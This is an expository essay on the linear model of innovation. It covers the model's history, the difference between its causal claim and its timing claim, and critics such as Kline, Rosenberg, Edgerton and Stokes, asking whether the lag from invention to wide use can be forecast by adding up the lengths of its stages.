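# The linear model of innovation, its critics, and whether innovation lags can be divided into stages

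## What is the linear model, and what does it mean to divide a lag into stages?

The linear model of innovation describes how new technology comes into use through a sequence of stages. The sequence starts with basic research, which has no particular application in view, and continues through applied research, development, production, and finally diffusion, the technology's spread among its users. Godin (2006), in *The Linear model of innovation*, describes the model as one of the first frameworks for relating science and technology to the economy. Many people trace it to a report that the engineer Vannevar Bush wrote for the US government in 1945. Scholars now mention it mostly to reject it. The best-known alternative is the chain-linked model, in which innovation starts from design and later steps keep correcting earlier ones.

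People still use the sequence, including for forecasting. Earlier technologies often took decades to get from an idea to wide use. A forecaster can split that delay into stages, assign each stage a length in years, and add up the years to estimate how long a young technology will take. Whether this works depends on exactly what the linear model means, which is easier to see once a few terms are defined.

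### The terms, and a microwave oven

An invention is the first working conception of a new product, process or method. An innovation is the first practical or commercial use of an invention. In *Innovation*, a guide to the research literature, Fagerberg (2003) says an invention becomes an innovation when it is first commercialized. The *Oslo Manual 2018* (OECD, 2018), the international handbook for innovation surveys, uses a slightly wider definition, in which an innovation is something that people have put into active use or made available for others to use. The wider definition is better here, since a hospital or an army can use something that nobody sells. In the phrase "innovation process", the word "innovation" is used more loosely to cover the whole course from idea to use. Diffusion is the spread of an innovation among its possible users.

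The microwave oven illustrates how the three differ. Percy Spencer, an engineer at the American company Raytheon, had the idea of cooking with microwaves, and *October 8, 1945* (APS News, 2015) gives that day as the date of the first patent. Raytheon tested the oven in a Boston restaurant and, according to Marsh (2022), released a commercial model, the Radarange, in 1947. If we date the invention by its patent, the invention came in 1945 and the innovation in 1947.

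Hardly anyone owned a microwave oven for a long time after that. According to IEEE Spectrum's *A History of the Microwave Oven*, the restaurant prototype was almost two metres tall and weighed about 340 kilograms, and the early Radarange sold in limited quantities to restaurants and commercial kitchens. A $1,295 wall unit for the home followed in 1955 and sold poorly. In 1965 Raytheon bought Amana, an Iowa appliance company, and two years later Amana released a $495 countertop model. MIT Technology Review attributes that step partly to Amana's experience in marketing and distributing consumer goods, which Raytheon had lacked. The Saturday Evening Post (2017) reports that more than 90 percent of US households had a microwave oven by 2001.

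An innovation lag is the time between two dated events in an innovation's history. For the microwave oven, the lag from patent to first sale was about two years, from patent to countertop model 22 years, and from patent to nearly every American kitchen 56 years. The word "lag" does not imply that anyone was at fault or that the delay was avoidable. Fagerberg notes that several decades between invention and innovation are not uncommon, often because a firm needs production skills, a distribution system and money as well as the idea, and sometimes because the need for the product has not yet arisen.

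A stage is a kind of work, such as research or scale-up, treated as one part of an innovation lag. The stage duration is the time from the start of a stage to its end, and the offset is the time from the start of that stage to the start of the next. Much of what follows depends on the difference between the two.

If the microwave oven's history is divided into development and diffusion, development was under way by 1945. If that stage includes the redesigns that made the oven small and cheap enough for a kitchen counter, it ran until 1967, a stage duration of 22 years. Diffusion began with the first sales in 1947 and lasted 54 years, if it ended when 90 percent of households had one. The offset between the starts of the two stages is only two years.

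Adding the durations of the two stages gives 76 years, but only 56 years passed. The sum counts the 20 years from 1947 to 1967 twice, because companies were selling microwave ovens and redesigning them at the same time. Adding the offset between the starts of the two stages (two years) to the duration of the last stage (54 years) gives the correct total.

The lengths of the stages add up to the total lag if we define development as ending with the first sale. Development then lasts two years and diffusion 54. But this definition excludes from development the work that turned a 340-kilogram restaurant machine into a household appliance. The stages follow one another without overlap because we chose a date to separate them, and a forecaster who applies the two-year figure to another technology should know that.

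### The causal claim and the timing claim

In Fagerberg's summary of the linear model, innovation is applied science and goes through well-defined stages: research, then development, then production and marketing. Balconi, Brusoni and Orsenigo (2008), in *In Defence of the Linear Model*, complain that a precise definition is hard to find in the critical literature, and that the model described there is largely a straw man.

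That version contains two claims. The causal claim is that innovation starts with a scientific finding, which prompts the later work. The timing claim is that each stage begins when the one before it ends. People tend to accept or reject both claims together, though neither implies the other.

Suppose a university chemist discovers an unexpected property of a material and spends five years working out why it occurs. After the first year, a company hears of the discovery and begins developing a product, which takes six years. The causal claim is true here because science started the innovation, but the timing claim is false because development began four years before the research ended. The stage durations add up to eleven years, although the product is ready after seven.

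Suppose a toolmaker's customers complain that a clamp slips. The toolmaker spends a year designing a better one from familiar parts and then, only once the design is final, spends two years equipping the workshop. No research went into the clamp, so the causal claim is false here. But each stage began when the previous one ended, so the clamp is ready after three years, the sum of the stage durations.

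Adding up stage durations therefore relies only on the linear model's timing claim, so criticism of the model doesn't necessarily undermine a forecast made this way. Fagerberg reports two objections that the engineer Stephen Kline and the economist Nathan Rosenberg raised in 1986. The first is that the chain of causation from science holds only for a minority of innovations, because firms usually start from a commercial need and from knowledge they already have. As the clamp shows, this objection could be entirely right and the stage durations could still be added. The second is that the model leaves out feedback, meaning information from a later stage that changes the work of an earlier one. This objection does bear on timing, because if a failure in production sends engineers back to the design, then design had not ended when production began.

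The timing claim requires each stage to begin exactly when the previous one ends. A fixed starting order is not enough, because stages can still overlap. In the chemist's case, research started before development, yet the sum was still four years too long. Idle time between stages produces the opposite error, a sum that is too short. Fagerberg mentions Leonardo da Vinci, who reportedly had quite advanced ideas for an airplane but lacked suitable materials, production skills and, above all, a source of power. Adding up the years that people spent designing and building aircraft would understate that lag, because most of it was spent waiting for the internal combustion engine. Stage durations add up to the whole lag when there is neither overlap nor waiting, or when the two happen to cancel.

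### Three uses of one sequence

Part of the confusion comes from the fact that people use the same list of stages for three different jobs.

One use of the linear model is to explain where innovations come from, often to help decide who should get public money. Because research comes first in the model, it is easy to take it for the critical element, and Fagerberg observes that the model suits the interests of scientists and the organizations that employ them. Dates matter little for this use, because if every useful product did originate in a laboratory finding, the case for funding laboratories would be much the same whether development took two years or thirty.

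The full chain from research to diffusion combines an explanation of how inventions originate with an explanation of how they spread. Godin (2013), in *Invention, Diffusion and Linear Models of Innovation*, finds two sequences in it, with separate histories. The sequence from research to development came from writers on management and economics, who wanted to know how inventions originate. The sequence from invention to diffusion came from anthropologists, who had been arguing over whether distant peoples with similar customs had invented them independently or borrowed them. A theory of what produces inventions can be correct even if a theory of how they spread is wrong. Forecasting wide use requires both theories, and also requires knowing how the two sequences join in time.

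The sequence also provides categories for budgets and statistics. The OECD sets the international rules for counting research and development (R&D) in its *Frascati Manual 2015*, which distinguishes three types of work by purpose. Basic research seeks new knowledge without a particular use in view, applied research seeks new knowledge for a specific practical aim, and experimental development draws on existing knowledge to make or improve products and processes. None of the definitions includes a date. The OECD adds that one type does not necessarily lead to the next, since development can inform basic research and basic research can lead directly to a new product.

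The US Department of Defense has a longer list of eight budget codes, set out in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). They include 6.1 for basic research, 6.2 for applied research, later codes for technology development and prototypes, and 6.7 for operational systems development. Two of the codes are not steps that a weapon passes through on its way to the field, although the numbering resembles a timeline. Code 6.6 is management support for work under any of the other codes, and 6.8 is a group of software pilot programs that the department added in its 2021 budget request.

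The department also spends under all these headings at once. Figures from NCSES, the US statistical agency for science and engineering, put its 2023 budget at about $2.8 billion for basic research and $7.7 billion for applied research. These figures show how much money went to each kind of work in a year. Project histories would be needed to show how long any one project spent on each kind, or whether it did two of them together. Still, it is easy to treat these categories as periods. Sargent (2018), in *Defense Science and Technology Funding*, a report for Congress, calls the first three codes the "three earliest stages" of the department's research and development.

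The Estonian Research Council's *Defining Experimental Development* (2019) illustrates the difference with a rule for classifying military projects, using the example of an air offence and defence system. Once the system has succeeded in trials, the developers may build a small production batch for operational tests, and that work no longer counts as R&D. If the tests then expose a problem that calls for new experimental development, the new work does count, as "feedback R&D". Spending thus returns to the earlier category later in the project. This is a sensible way to classify spending, but it would be a poor way to date a project's stages, because a single category can cover two separate periods with production in between.

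Godin argues that statistics are a main reason the linear model has survived so much criticism. Governments need categories for counting money, and a list of stages can be useful for that even if the stages never follow one another in time. If Godin is right, the model's survival gives a forecaster very little evidence about whether innovation happens in that order.

The remaining use is as a clock. A forecaster dates the events in the histories of some past technologies, divides each lag into stages and works out a typical length for each stage. The forecaster then decides which stage a new technology has reached and adds up the typical lengths of the stages still to come. Adding them up assumes the timing claim. A forecast based on a whole lag doesn't require any assumption about stages. For example, someone might guess that another appliance will take 56 years to reach nearly every American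 kitchen because the microwave oven did, though this is a loose analogy and may well be wrong.

This now matters most for artificial intelligence. Some forecasts put decades between a conceptual advance in AI and its mature use across the economy, because several stages still lie ahead and each took years in the history of earlier technologies. This is the staging argument, which uses the sequence of stages to estimate how long the process will take. The estimate depends heavily on how much the stages overlap. Three ten-year stages take thirty years if each starts when the previous one ends, but fourteen if each starts two years after the previous one starts.

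## Where did the linear model come from, and did anyone believe it?

Godin (2009), in *The Linear Model of Innovation (II)*, found a complete sequence from pure science to mass production published in 1928, though most accounts trace the linear model to Vannevar Bush's 1945 report. At least one historian denies that the model is in Bush's report. Who drew up the stages, and why, matters to a forecaster because a list made by people who had timed past innovations would carry some information about how long each stage takes.

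### Maurice Holland's research cycle

Maurice Holland, who directed the engineering and industrial research division of the US National Research Council, wrote the 1928 sequence. The council began as an advisory body during the First World War and later campaigned to get more companies to do research. Its 1920 directory listed about 300 industrial laboratories. To raise that number, Holland's division gave speeches, published circulars and took executives on tours of laboratories. Holland set out his "research cycle" in a book celebrating the centenary of the American Institute of the City of New York. The cycle had seven steps: pure science research, applied research, invention, industrial research, industrial application, standardization and mass production.

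Holland used the cycle to try to persuade executives that a laboratory would shorten what he called the "time lag" between a scientific discovery and mass production. He judged whether research was useful to industry by whether it shortened this lag. His evidence was a set of brief industrial histories. For electricity, he named Volta (1779) as the discoverer, Sturgeon (1825) as the man who applied the discovery to an electromagnet, and Faraday (1831) as the inventor of the dynamo, followed by Siemens as developer and Edison as the one who put it to industrial use. The automobile took only eight years, from Selden in 1895 to Ford in 1903. Older industries had done without research and, by Holland's account, had needed centuries to get as far. He wrote that textile technology had hardly changed since King Tut until the industry took up research and cut its lag to under fifty years.

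This is weak evidence that research speeds things up. Holland picked five modern industries that had already succeeded and compared them with trades that were centuries old before industrial laboratories existed. Much else had changed too, including transport, energy and finance. The automobile's history, as Godin summarizes it, doesn't include a scientific discovery.

Holland also thought that the lag could be used for prediction. He knew of "no surer method of forecasting industrial futures" than to look at how long industry took to apply discoveries in pure science. That makes him a forerunner of the staging argument, but his main claim was that the lag shrinks when people organize research well. A forecaster who expects typical stage lengths from the past to hold uses the same kind of list as Holland but rejects that claim.

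The sociologist William Ogburn had written about lags in 1922, before Holland did, but Godin could not establish whether Holland took the idea from him. Ogburn's own forecasting rule, published in 1937, used a single lag with no stages. Under this rule, an invention needs roughly a quarter of a century to reach a finished form and wide use, so people can see its effects coming some years ahead.

### Maclaurin and the Bowman Committee

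Godin credits the economist Rupert Maclaurin, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), with a more serious version of the theory. Maclaurin had studied under Joseph Schumpeter, who held that waves of innovation drive capitalist development. Maclaurin spent years on the history of particular industries, including radio, and documented it far better than Holland had.

Maclaurin also worked on the background to Bush's report. Backhouse and Maas (2017) reconstruct this episode from archives in *A Road Not Taken*. In November 1944 President Roosevelt asked Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office, how the state should support science in peacetime. Roosevelt posed four questions, and Bush passed the one about aid to public and private research to a committee under the geographer Isaiah Bowman. Maclaurin was the committee's secretary, and the economist Paul Samuelson was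 his assistant. The historians of science Henry Guerlac and I. Bernard Cohen helped prepare the committee's material.

The committee's many arguments about categories were really about money and control. Its steering group considered the term "fundamental" science before settling on "pure", as opposed to "applied". "Pure" also implied that neither the state nor industry should direct the scientist. If nobody could plan pure research, the natural policy was for the government to pay universities and leave them alone. The physicist Isidor Rabi disliked this and told the committee that at least three quarters of the 600 people at the Radiation Laboratory, a large wartime project at MIT, would happily go on working in a similar setting. Samuelson and Guerlac also thought the war had shown what organized research could do.

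The final report kept the distinction between pure and applied research, but the committee added a third category, "background" research, which covered such things as geological maps, weather data and physical constants. The committee needed this category because the work needed a particular funder. Industry was unlikely to pay for it, and the government was well placed to do it. Background research doesn't come before or after applied research in any sequence.

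The committee's papers did include a sequence, though. Maclaurin chaired a subcommittee on research and industrial development, and its report described the introduction of an innovation as the "final stage of a highly complex chain of interrelated activities". The chain began with new scientific principles and ran through invention, development and testing. The subcommittee's example was radio, which had not existed as an industry in 1919 but was by then a major employer.

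The steering group assumed that many important new industries had started with fundamental research by individual university scientists. Karl Compton, MIT's president, claimed that the history of science clearly showed this.

### What Bush wrote

Bush's own report, *Science: The Endless Frontier*, is better known for describing basic research in financial terms. Pirtle (2026), in *A better mythology for science?*, quotes Bush's statement that basic research provides scientific capital and "creates the fund from which the practical applications of knowledge must be drawn". Bush also warned that a nation that depended on others for its new basic knowledge would be slow in its industrial progress, however great its mechanical skill.

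Bush's image of a fund supports the linear model's causal claim, that applications depend on basic research, but leaves the timing claim open. People can draw on a fund while others are still paying into it, and the money may sit there for a week or a century. His warning about slow progress compares whole nations and doesn't indicate how long any one innovation should take. Bush did not call any of this a model. According to Pirtle, an engineer and science policy researcher at Arizona State University, he also never argued that basic science, applied science and engineering could not strongly affect one another.

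The National Science Foundation (NSF), the funding agency that grew out of Bush's report, stated the model more plainly a few years later. Its second annual report, quoted in Works in Progress' *Innovation is not linear*, set out a "technological sequence" of basic research, applied research and development, in which "each of the successive stages depends upon the preceding". The NSF had an obvious interest in this point, since its business was basic research. It also argued that more money for applied work, without matching support for basic research, would produce only minor refinements of obsolete equipment.

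This is about as close to the textbook linear model as an official document gets. Yet the link between the stages is still dependence, and applied research can depend on basic research that ended decades ago or is still under way.

### How the steps came together

Godin argues that three scientific communities put together the chain from basic research to diffusion in three steps. His other papers show how several of the pieces were joined. Scientists had long contrasted pure with applied research. Industrial managers added development, which their firms already treated as a separate job. In 1920 C. E. K. Mees, who ran Eastman Kodak's research laboratory, described how work on a new product passed from the scientific department to a development department, a sort of small-scale factory, and then to full manufacturing. His stages more or less matched the departments of a firm. Economists then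 extended the chain to the market. Maclaurin's first version stopped at commercialization, and he added diffusion in 1953.

Diffusion was already the second half of the anthropologists' older sequence. According to Godin, their dispute over independent invention and borrowing had produced some extreme positions, such as the anatomist G. E. Smith's claim that civilization had spread from a single center, Egypt. American anthropologists settled the dispute in the 1920s by treating invention and diffusion as successive steps. Clark Wissler wrote in 1923 of invention followed by diffusion, and in 1928 R. B. Dixon put discovery before both.

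This order is close to a logical truth. As Dixon pointed out, every cultural trait must have appeared for a first time, and nothing can spread before it exists. The other half of the full chain, in which research comes before development, is less certain because people can develop a product from familiar parts.

Even the firmer half shows only which process starts first. Bronisław Malinowski, another anthropologist in the dispute, argued in 1927 that people never merely copy what they borrow, and that diffusion is always a readaptation, "a truly creative process". If he was right, invention continues for as long as diffusion does, much as engineers kept redesigning the microwave oven for twenty years after the first sale.

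By 1963 the consulting firm Arthur D. Little was calling the sequence of invention, innovation and diffusion conventional, but people meant different things by "diffusion". The economist Edwin Mansfield, whose 1968 version became standard, used it to mean the replacement of an old technology by a new one within firms. The anthropologists had used it to mean the spread of a practice through whole societies, so a diffusion time from one tradition can't simply be substituted for one from the other.

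### Edgerton's objection

The historian David Edgerton argues in *The ‘Haldane Principle’ and other invented traditions in science policy* that nobody important ever held the linear model. He takes the model to combine three ideas: that basic research is the main source of innovation, that innovation proceeds in sequence, and that the resulting innovation is the main source of economic growth. In his account, academics invented the model in the 1980s as a description of the past, and there are only a few earlier references to it. He also says that it is not in Bush's report.

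Edgerton compares the linear model with the Haldane Principle, a British doctrine about the independence of publicly funded research that supposedly dates from a government report of 1918. He searched parliamentary records, the journal *Nature* and the scholarly archive JSTOR, and concluded that the principle did not exist as a science policy doctrine in 1962. Lord Hailsham, a Conservative politician, introduced it soon afterwards during a quarrel with Labour. Unlike the Haldane Principle, the linear model never had supporters. Edgerton thinks it survived because critics could make their own proposals look radically new by claiming that past policy rested on a naive theory.

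Edgerton looks to the British government's scientific advisers for evidence of what informed people thought. Sir Henry Tizard argued in 1948 that British industry needed first "to apply what is already known", more than it needed a general expansion of research. He cited Switzerland and Sweden as countries that were doing well this way. Solly Zuckerman, chief adviser from 1964 to 1971, had some inkling that countries which spent more on research did not grow faster. Edgerton says anyone involved also knew that the big money went to large projects that developed existing techniques for military and industrial customers.

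Pirtle replies that Edgerton is "technically correct but practically irrelevant", because people in government took the linear model as received wisdom whatever Bush had called it. He adds that Edgerton accepts that Bush put basic science first, as a kind of reservoir. By Pirtle's account, Godin thought that he and Edgerton agreed in substance, despite Edgerton's concern with the word "model".

The dispute is partly about the label, and Edgerton's case is strong there because the label came long after Bush. But his statement that no serious analyst held the view is too strong if the view is only that research, development and production form a sequence. Holland, Maclaurin's subcommittee and the NSF all put that in writing between 1928 and the early 1950s. Edgerton can answer that his definition is stricter, and someone could accept the sequence without thinking that basic research drives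 economic growth. However, the sources he cites are British, while the clearest statements of the sequence are American. It is also hard to tell what the American writers privately believed, because Holland was recruiting companies and the NSF was asking for money.

It is unclear how much the sequence influenced decisions. Edgerton looks at where the money went, while Pirtle looks at how engineers think. American engineering students spend most of their first two years on mathematics and science before they take applied classes. Some managers, he says, go on to expect every test to succeed, as if engineering only applied what science had already settled. Both could be right, because a government can spend most of its research budget on development while its officials justify the budget with a story about basic science. We can't tell from spending totals or course timetables how much difference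 that story made.

### The White House rejects the model

In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, declared in *Science: A New Golden Age* that the linear model "no longer holds" (Kratsios 2026). He was replying to a letter from Trump that openly imitated Roosevelt's letter to Bush. Kratsios argues that discovery now moves back and forth between fundamental and applied work, and that industry does much of both. American companies spend around $700 billion a year on research and development, more than three times as much as government and higher education combined. Corporate laboratories produced both the transistor and the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Kratsios also borrows the political scientist Donald Stokes's point that research can aim at understanding and use at the same time.

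Kratsios is less clear about whether the model ever held. He says it was a simplification even in 1945, but also that the division of labor it described, with universities seeking understanding and industry making products, was natural and productive at the time. He credits Bush with the progression from basic research through applied research to development, an attribution that Edgerton rejects.

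*Science: A Long Wave*, from the Consortium for Science, Policy and Outcomes (CSPO) at Arizona State University, objects to Kratsios's history. It agrees that the linear model is inadequate but calls the White House report "strangely ahistorical", because American policy had been adapting to that inadequacy since the 1970s. Productivity was stagnating then, and in the 1980s Japanese firms took a growing share of the market for semiconductors, which Americans had invented. Congress gave universities stronger reasons to patent and license their discoveries. The government backed research centers shared by universities and industry, and SEMATECH, a consortium meant to improve American chip manufacturing, began in 1987. The essay also recalls a 1997 graduate seminar in which the professor left Bush off the reading list and taught the linear model through its limitations.

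This fits Edgerton's suspicion that reformers keep rediscovering the model in order to reject it, though not exactly, because the CSPO essay treats Bush's model as real and, for its time, productive. Pirtle, a colleague who commented on a draft of the essay, was more struck by the novelty, since he could not recall a major report from the White House science office that had attacked the linear model so openly.

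Pirtle's own objection concerns the report's annex, a budget memorandum that Kratsios signed with Russell Vought, the White House budget director. They ask federal agencies to raise the share of "foundational research" relative to later-stage development, and to explain, if they want to expand development significantly, why the work would not happen without federal money. They repeatedly describe foundational fields as ones that "underpin" technologies. In the conclusion of the main report, Kratsios calls science "the pool of knowledge that underlies our technological pursuit", which is very close to Bush's image of a fund. Pirtle thinks this restores the hierarchy that the opening chapters reject.

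He is right about the language, but the policy is easier to defend. In the memorandum, foundational research includes the engineering sciences and work inspired by a practical use, as Pirtle acknowledges. Kratsios and Vought also argue that public money does more good in foundational research because companies tend to neglect work whose benefits arrive late and spread widely. Someone could accept that argument and still think that innovation runs in loops.

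### Stages without durations

In the memorandum, Kratsios and Vought also ask each agency to classify its proposed work by type of research and development, and to report each type as a percentage of its portfolio. Godin thinks this statistical use of the categories has kept the linear model alive, and it continues here even though the memorandum declares the model dead. Like the defense department's budget codes, the percentages track money and not time.

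The stages could hardly be timed when the sequence was taking shape, because nobody had agreed where one ended and the next began. In 1941 R. Stevens, of Arthur D. Little, listed five stages from pure science to production, including bench research and a pilot plant. Stevens also reported wide disagreement about where research gave way to commercial development. Godin finds that standard definitions arrived only in the 1950s and 1960s. In *The Changing Identity of Research*, Godin and Schauz (2016) describe how the meaning of "research" was also widening, from academic work to research and development in industry and government.

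Maclaurin proposed statistics for each of his steps, most of them counts and sums. According to Godin, he suggested major contributions and prizes for pure science, patents and numbers of research workers for invention, sales and investment for innovation, and new firms and their capital for finance. He proposed recording how long a step took only for the last one, acceptance by users.

Holland came closest to a timetable, but he gave each step at most one date. The 46 years between Volta and Sturgeon in his history of electricity separate two events, and pure research on electricity continued after the second. Faraday, whom Holland lists under invention, was doing some of the century's most important pure research in 1831. Such dates can at best give the offset between one step and the next. The people who built the sequence wanted to organize research, fund it or sell it, and none of them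 derived the stages from measured durations.

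## What did the critics show, and what can be said in reply?

In 1991 Nathan Rosenberg wrote that everybody knew the linear model was dead, and that it had already had "numerous decent burials". Oliveira (2014), in *Technology and basic science*, quotes the remark to show how quickly people came to repeat that the model was wrong without giving the arguments against it. Those arguments are mostly about where innovations come from. Only some of them bear on the timing claim, which has to hold for stage durations to be added up.

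### The chain-linked model

The most influential attack on the linear model came in 1986, when Kline and Rosenberg's *An Overview of Innovation* objected that the model has no feedback from later stages to earlier ones. Engineers need that feedback because they don't know enough to get every design right the first time. They learn from failed tests, production problems, sales figures and complaints.

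Kline and Rosenberg replaced the linear model with the chain-linked model, a diagram with five kinds of path. The central chain starts with a potential market and a first design, continues through detailed design and testing, then redesign and production, and ends with distribution and marketing. Research is not one of these steps. The first design may be an invention, by which they mean something that would not have been obvious to a skilled practitioner. More often, they say, it is an "analytic design", in which engineers rearrange or modify existing components to do a new job, or to do an old one better or more cheaply.

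Kline and Rosenberg's chain is still a sequence, though. It starts with design instead of research, then follows the linear model's order.

The feedback links run the other way. Short ones connect neighboring steps, and longer ones carry what users have learned back to the next round of design. Kline and Rosenberg illustrate this with the first two American jet airliners. Boeing's 707 did better than Douglas's DC-8, partly because it reached the market earlier, but perhaps more because Boeing quickly corrected its early misjudgments about size and range. Boeing changed the design in response to customers, who come last in the linear model.

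Other links connect the whole chain to stored knowledge and research, and give the model its name. People who hit a technical problem look first at what is already known and turn to new research only if that fails. Kline and Rosenberg draw the return path from research as a dashed line because research may not produce an answer. The kind of research people need depends on where in the chain they are stuck. A new design may call for work that looks just like academic science. During development, the question is more likely to be whether an aircraft or a power plant is stable when all its parts work together, and in production, how to make a component more cheaply.

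The direct link between research and invention represents the case that the linear model treats as normal, in which new science makes an innovation possible. Kline and Rosenberg think radical innovations of this kind, such as semiconductors, lasers and genetic engineering, are rare but important, because they can create whole industries. Design also influences science. To analyze the flow of air over wings, Ludwig Prandtl had to invent a method that later grew into a branch of mathematics.

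The remaining path is the support that products and instruments give to science. Pasteur's work depended on the microscope and Galileo's on the telescope. Companies also pay for long-range research in the fields behind their products. Kline and Rosenberg list that research separately in their conclusion, which makes six paths instead of five, so the exact number matters little.

Micaëlli, Forest and colleagues (2014), in *How to improve Kline and Rosenberg's chain-linked model of innovation*, point out that the diagram names no actors, leaves out the laws, schools and infrastructure around a firm, and may not describe long-run change. They add that it does not explain which events trigger each activity, and this gap matters most for forecasting. An arrow from production back to design means that work can return there, but the diagram doesn't show how often it does or how many months this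 adds.

### A carburetor and a bicycle

Kline and Rosenberg work through the example of an engineer who wants a car engine to run on a very lean mixture, with little fuel for the amount of air, to save fuel and reduce pollution. Fuel and air then have to mix almost molecule by molecule, which ordinary carburetors came nowhere near doing. The engineer needs to know a great deal about turbulent mixing.

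The engineer first asks whether any familiar device would do the job. None would, so the engineer asks well-informed colleagues, then searches the literature, and then discusses with specialists what is known and what might work. Research or development should begin only if the specialists have no answer, because it is by far the slowest and most expensive option.

In this case, M. R. Showalter had already developed and patented a new carburetor system, although the science that would let engineers optimize it did not yet exist. One of the chapter's two authors was proposing government-supported research to supply that science, and the two expected useful results only some years later. Meanwhile, American car companies were strongly resisting the new system.

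In this case, the goal came first, then the patented design, and the basic research was still to come. The first device did not have to wait for that research, whose results would have gone into better versions. A forecaster who added the research time to the development time would overestimate how long the first device took. However, two critics of the linear model chose this illustration, and one of them wanted funding for the research. It doesn't show how often innovation happens this way.

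The bicycle is a clearer example of innovation without the science. Kline and Rosenberg report that an expert in dynamics and control had recently tried and failed to analyze the stability of an ordinary bicycle with a rider. By their account, nobody had an acceptable analysis a century after the bicycle's invention. Builders had kept improving the machine anyway, and a five-year-old can learn to balance on one in a few tries.

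The bicycle shows that science does not always come first, but it is weaker evidence about how far people can get without science. According to Works in Progress, the smallpox vaccine of 1796 also worked without a theory, but nobody repeated the success with another disease for almost ninety years, until germ theory arrived. The essay suggests that inventors can cross the gap between known science and a desired invention by experiment if the gap is short. Aspirin, for instance, went on sale in 1899, but scientists did not explain how it works until 1971.

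Kline and Rosenberg accept that innovation needs science. They distinguish the whole stock of knowledge from the small amount that researchers add each year, and call it "ludicrous" to suppose that anyone could do important innovation with only the last two years' science. Oliveira thinks this argument was meant to undermine public funding for research. That motive is hard to establish, and their chapter also gives companies reasons to keep up their own scientific work. A simpler reply is that everything now in the stock was once new research.

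So the causal claim holds in a weak form, close to Bush's image of basic research as a fund of knowledge that inventors draw on. A new engine may depend on thermodynamics, but the decades physicists spent on thermodynamics are not part of the time it took to develop the engine.

### Does demand come first?

Innovations may start more often with customers' needs than with research. Kline and Rosenberg cite Donald Marquis's tabulation of more than 1,000 successful innovations. Almost three quarters reportedly began with a perceived market need, and only a quarter with a technical opportunity. In 1974 James Utterback combined earlier studies and put the share motivated by demand at 60 to 80 percent.

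These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. *A Research Retrospective of Innovation Inception and Success* (Chidamber and Kon, 1993) reviews eight studies on either side of the question. One of them, published by Marquis and Sumner Myers in 1969, found that the primary factor was a technical opportunity in 21 percent of innovations, market factors in 45 percent and manufacturing in 30 percent. Demand reaches three quarters only if manufacturing needs count as demand. A factory manager may need a cheaper process, but most people don't think of that kind of need when they hear that the market leads innovation. Myers and Marquis also said that their study was descriptive and did not show causes.

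Rosenberg had criticized evidence of this kind seven years before he cited some of it. In *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, Mowery and Rosenberg (1979) examined the studies most often cited as evidence that demand drives innovation, and thought their definitions of demand were far too broad. People want endless things, so one can always find a want behind a product after the fact. Mowery and Rosenberg proposed using the term "demand pull" only where the demand curve had demonstrably shifted, meaning that buyers had become willing to buy more at a given price. They also objected that the studies left out basic research and often examined how innovations spread rather than how they arose. In their view, demand is necessary for innovation but not sufficient.

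Many of the studies also looked only at successes. A product that sold well must have met some need, so finding a need in its history is close to a tautology. Project SAPPHO, a British study from the 1970s, tried to avoid this problem by pairing successful innovations with failed ones. But the two products in a pair had to compete for the same market, which would tend to exclude products too new to have a market. Even so, two of the four strongest predictors of success in SAPPHO were scientific: the firm's strength in research and development, and its contacts with outside scientists and engineers.

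The period that a study covers also affects the answer. Utterback reported that the information behind an innovation appeared eight to fifteen years before it was used, so a study that follows a project for only a few years will probably miss the science. Casey's 1976 history of high-fructose corn syrup, which used records from 1932 to 1972, traced this very profitable sweetener to medical research on cell metabolism that had nothing to do with sweeteners as a product. Chidamber and Kon conclude that the results depend heavily on how researchers set up their studies. Studies of firms and projects tend to favor demand, while economy-wide studies and single case histories give mixed results.

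The evidence that research doesn't start most innovations is stronger than the evidence that demand does. Even if we ignore the market figures, a technical opportunity came first in only about a fifth or a quarter of cases, and an engineer can spot such an opportunity without any new research. A long history like Casey's might uncover forgotten science behind some of the other cases, but those innovations would again depend on old research.

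None of this weakens the timing claim much. Chidamber and Kon observe that the extreme versions of both views assume a linear process, with science at one end and the market at the other. The views differ on which end the process starts from. The toolmaker whose customers complained about a slipping clamp was responding to demand, but each stage of that project still began only after the previous one had finished. Kline and Rosenberg come closer to the timing problem when they call the contrast between push and pull artificial. They argue that each market need leads to a new design and each successful design changes the market, so the process keeps returning to earlier steps.

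### Pasteur's Quadrant

Donald Stokes, the political scientist on whom Kratsios drew in 2026, objected that the linear model divides research as if a scientist had to choose between seeking understanding and seeking something useful. In *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997), Stokes asked separately whether research aims at fundamental understanding and whether it aims at a use, which gives a grid of four boxes. The physicist Niels Bohr sought only understanding when he studied the structure of the atom, while Thomas Edison sought only use. Pasteur sought both, so his work does not fit well anywhere on a line from basic to applied research.

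Pasteur's career is the best evidence for this. Works in Progress recounts how his work for makers of wine, beer and vinegar led him to discover the role of microbes in fermentation and the existence of organisms that live without oxygen. His research also led to practical advances. When an experiment on chicken cholera went wrong, he saw that the result could be used to protect against disease, which led to the first vaccines created in a laboratory.

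One can accept all this and still think that science with no use in view deserves a place of its own. The economist Richard Nelson doubted that scientists who set out in 1900 to look inside the body would ever have discovered X-rays, or that a search for better long-distance communication would have produced Maxwell's equations and radio. Some of the most useful findings came from people who were looking for something else. Stokes's grid has a box for research with no use in view, so this is mainly a reason not to put all the funding into Pasteur's box, rather than an objection to Stokes.

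Stokes also separated two ideas that critics of the linear model often treat as one. In passages that Oliveira quotes, Stokes says the model's neat sequence was so easy to attack that it drew criticism away from another assumption, that most or all technology is ultimately rooted in science. Stokes thought Bush held this second view but had never endorsed the sequence, and that Bush knew the lags between discovery and use varied. Stokes's distinction is very close to the one between the causal claim and the timing claim.

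Research aimed at a practical use can still finish decades before anyone develops a product, so a scientist's motive doesn't determine when research ends. The stages are harder to date when the same people pursue understanding and use at once, as they did at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone system. The team that invented the transistor there repeatedly revised the theory of semiconductors to explain its experimental results. Each revision made the next engineering step possible, from failed prototypes to the first working transistor and then to the improved type that became standard. Because the team alternated between research and development, nobody could say in which month one ended and the other began.

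### Rothwell's generations and parallel work

In 1994 Roy Rothwell, an innovation researcher at the University of Sussex, arranged the competing models into five generations. Companies began in the 1950s with technology push, which is essentially the linear model, and moved in the 1960s to market pull. The third generation combined the two and added feedback, much as Kline and Rosenberg's model does. Rothwell based the fourth on leading Japanese manufacturers, whose departments worked on a new product in parallel and brought in suppliers early. In the fifth, companies form networks with suppliers, customers and partners, and use computer tools to speed up their work together.

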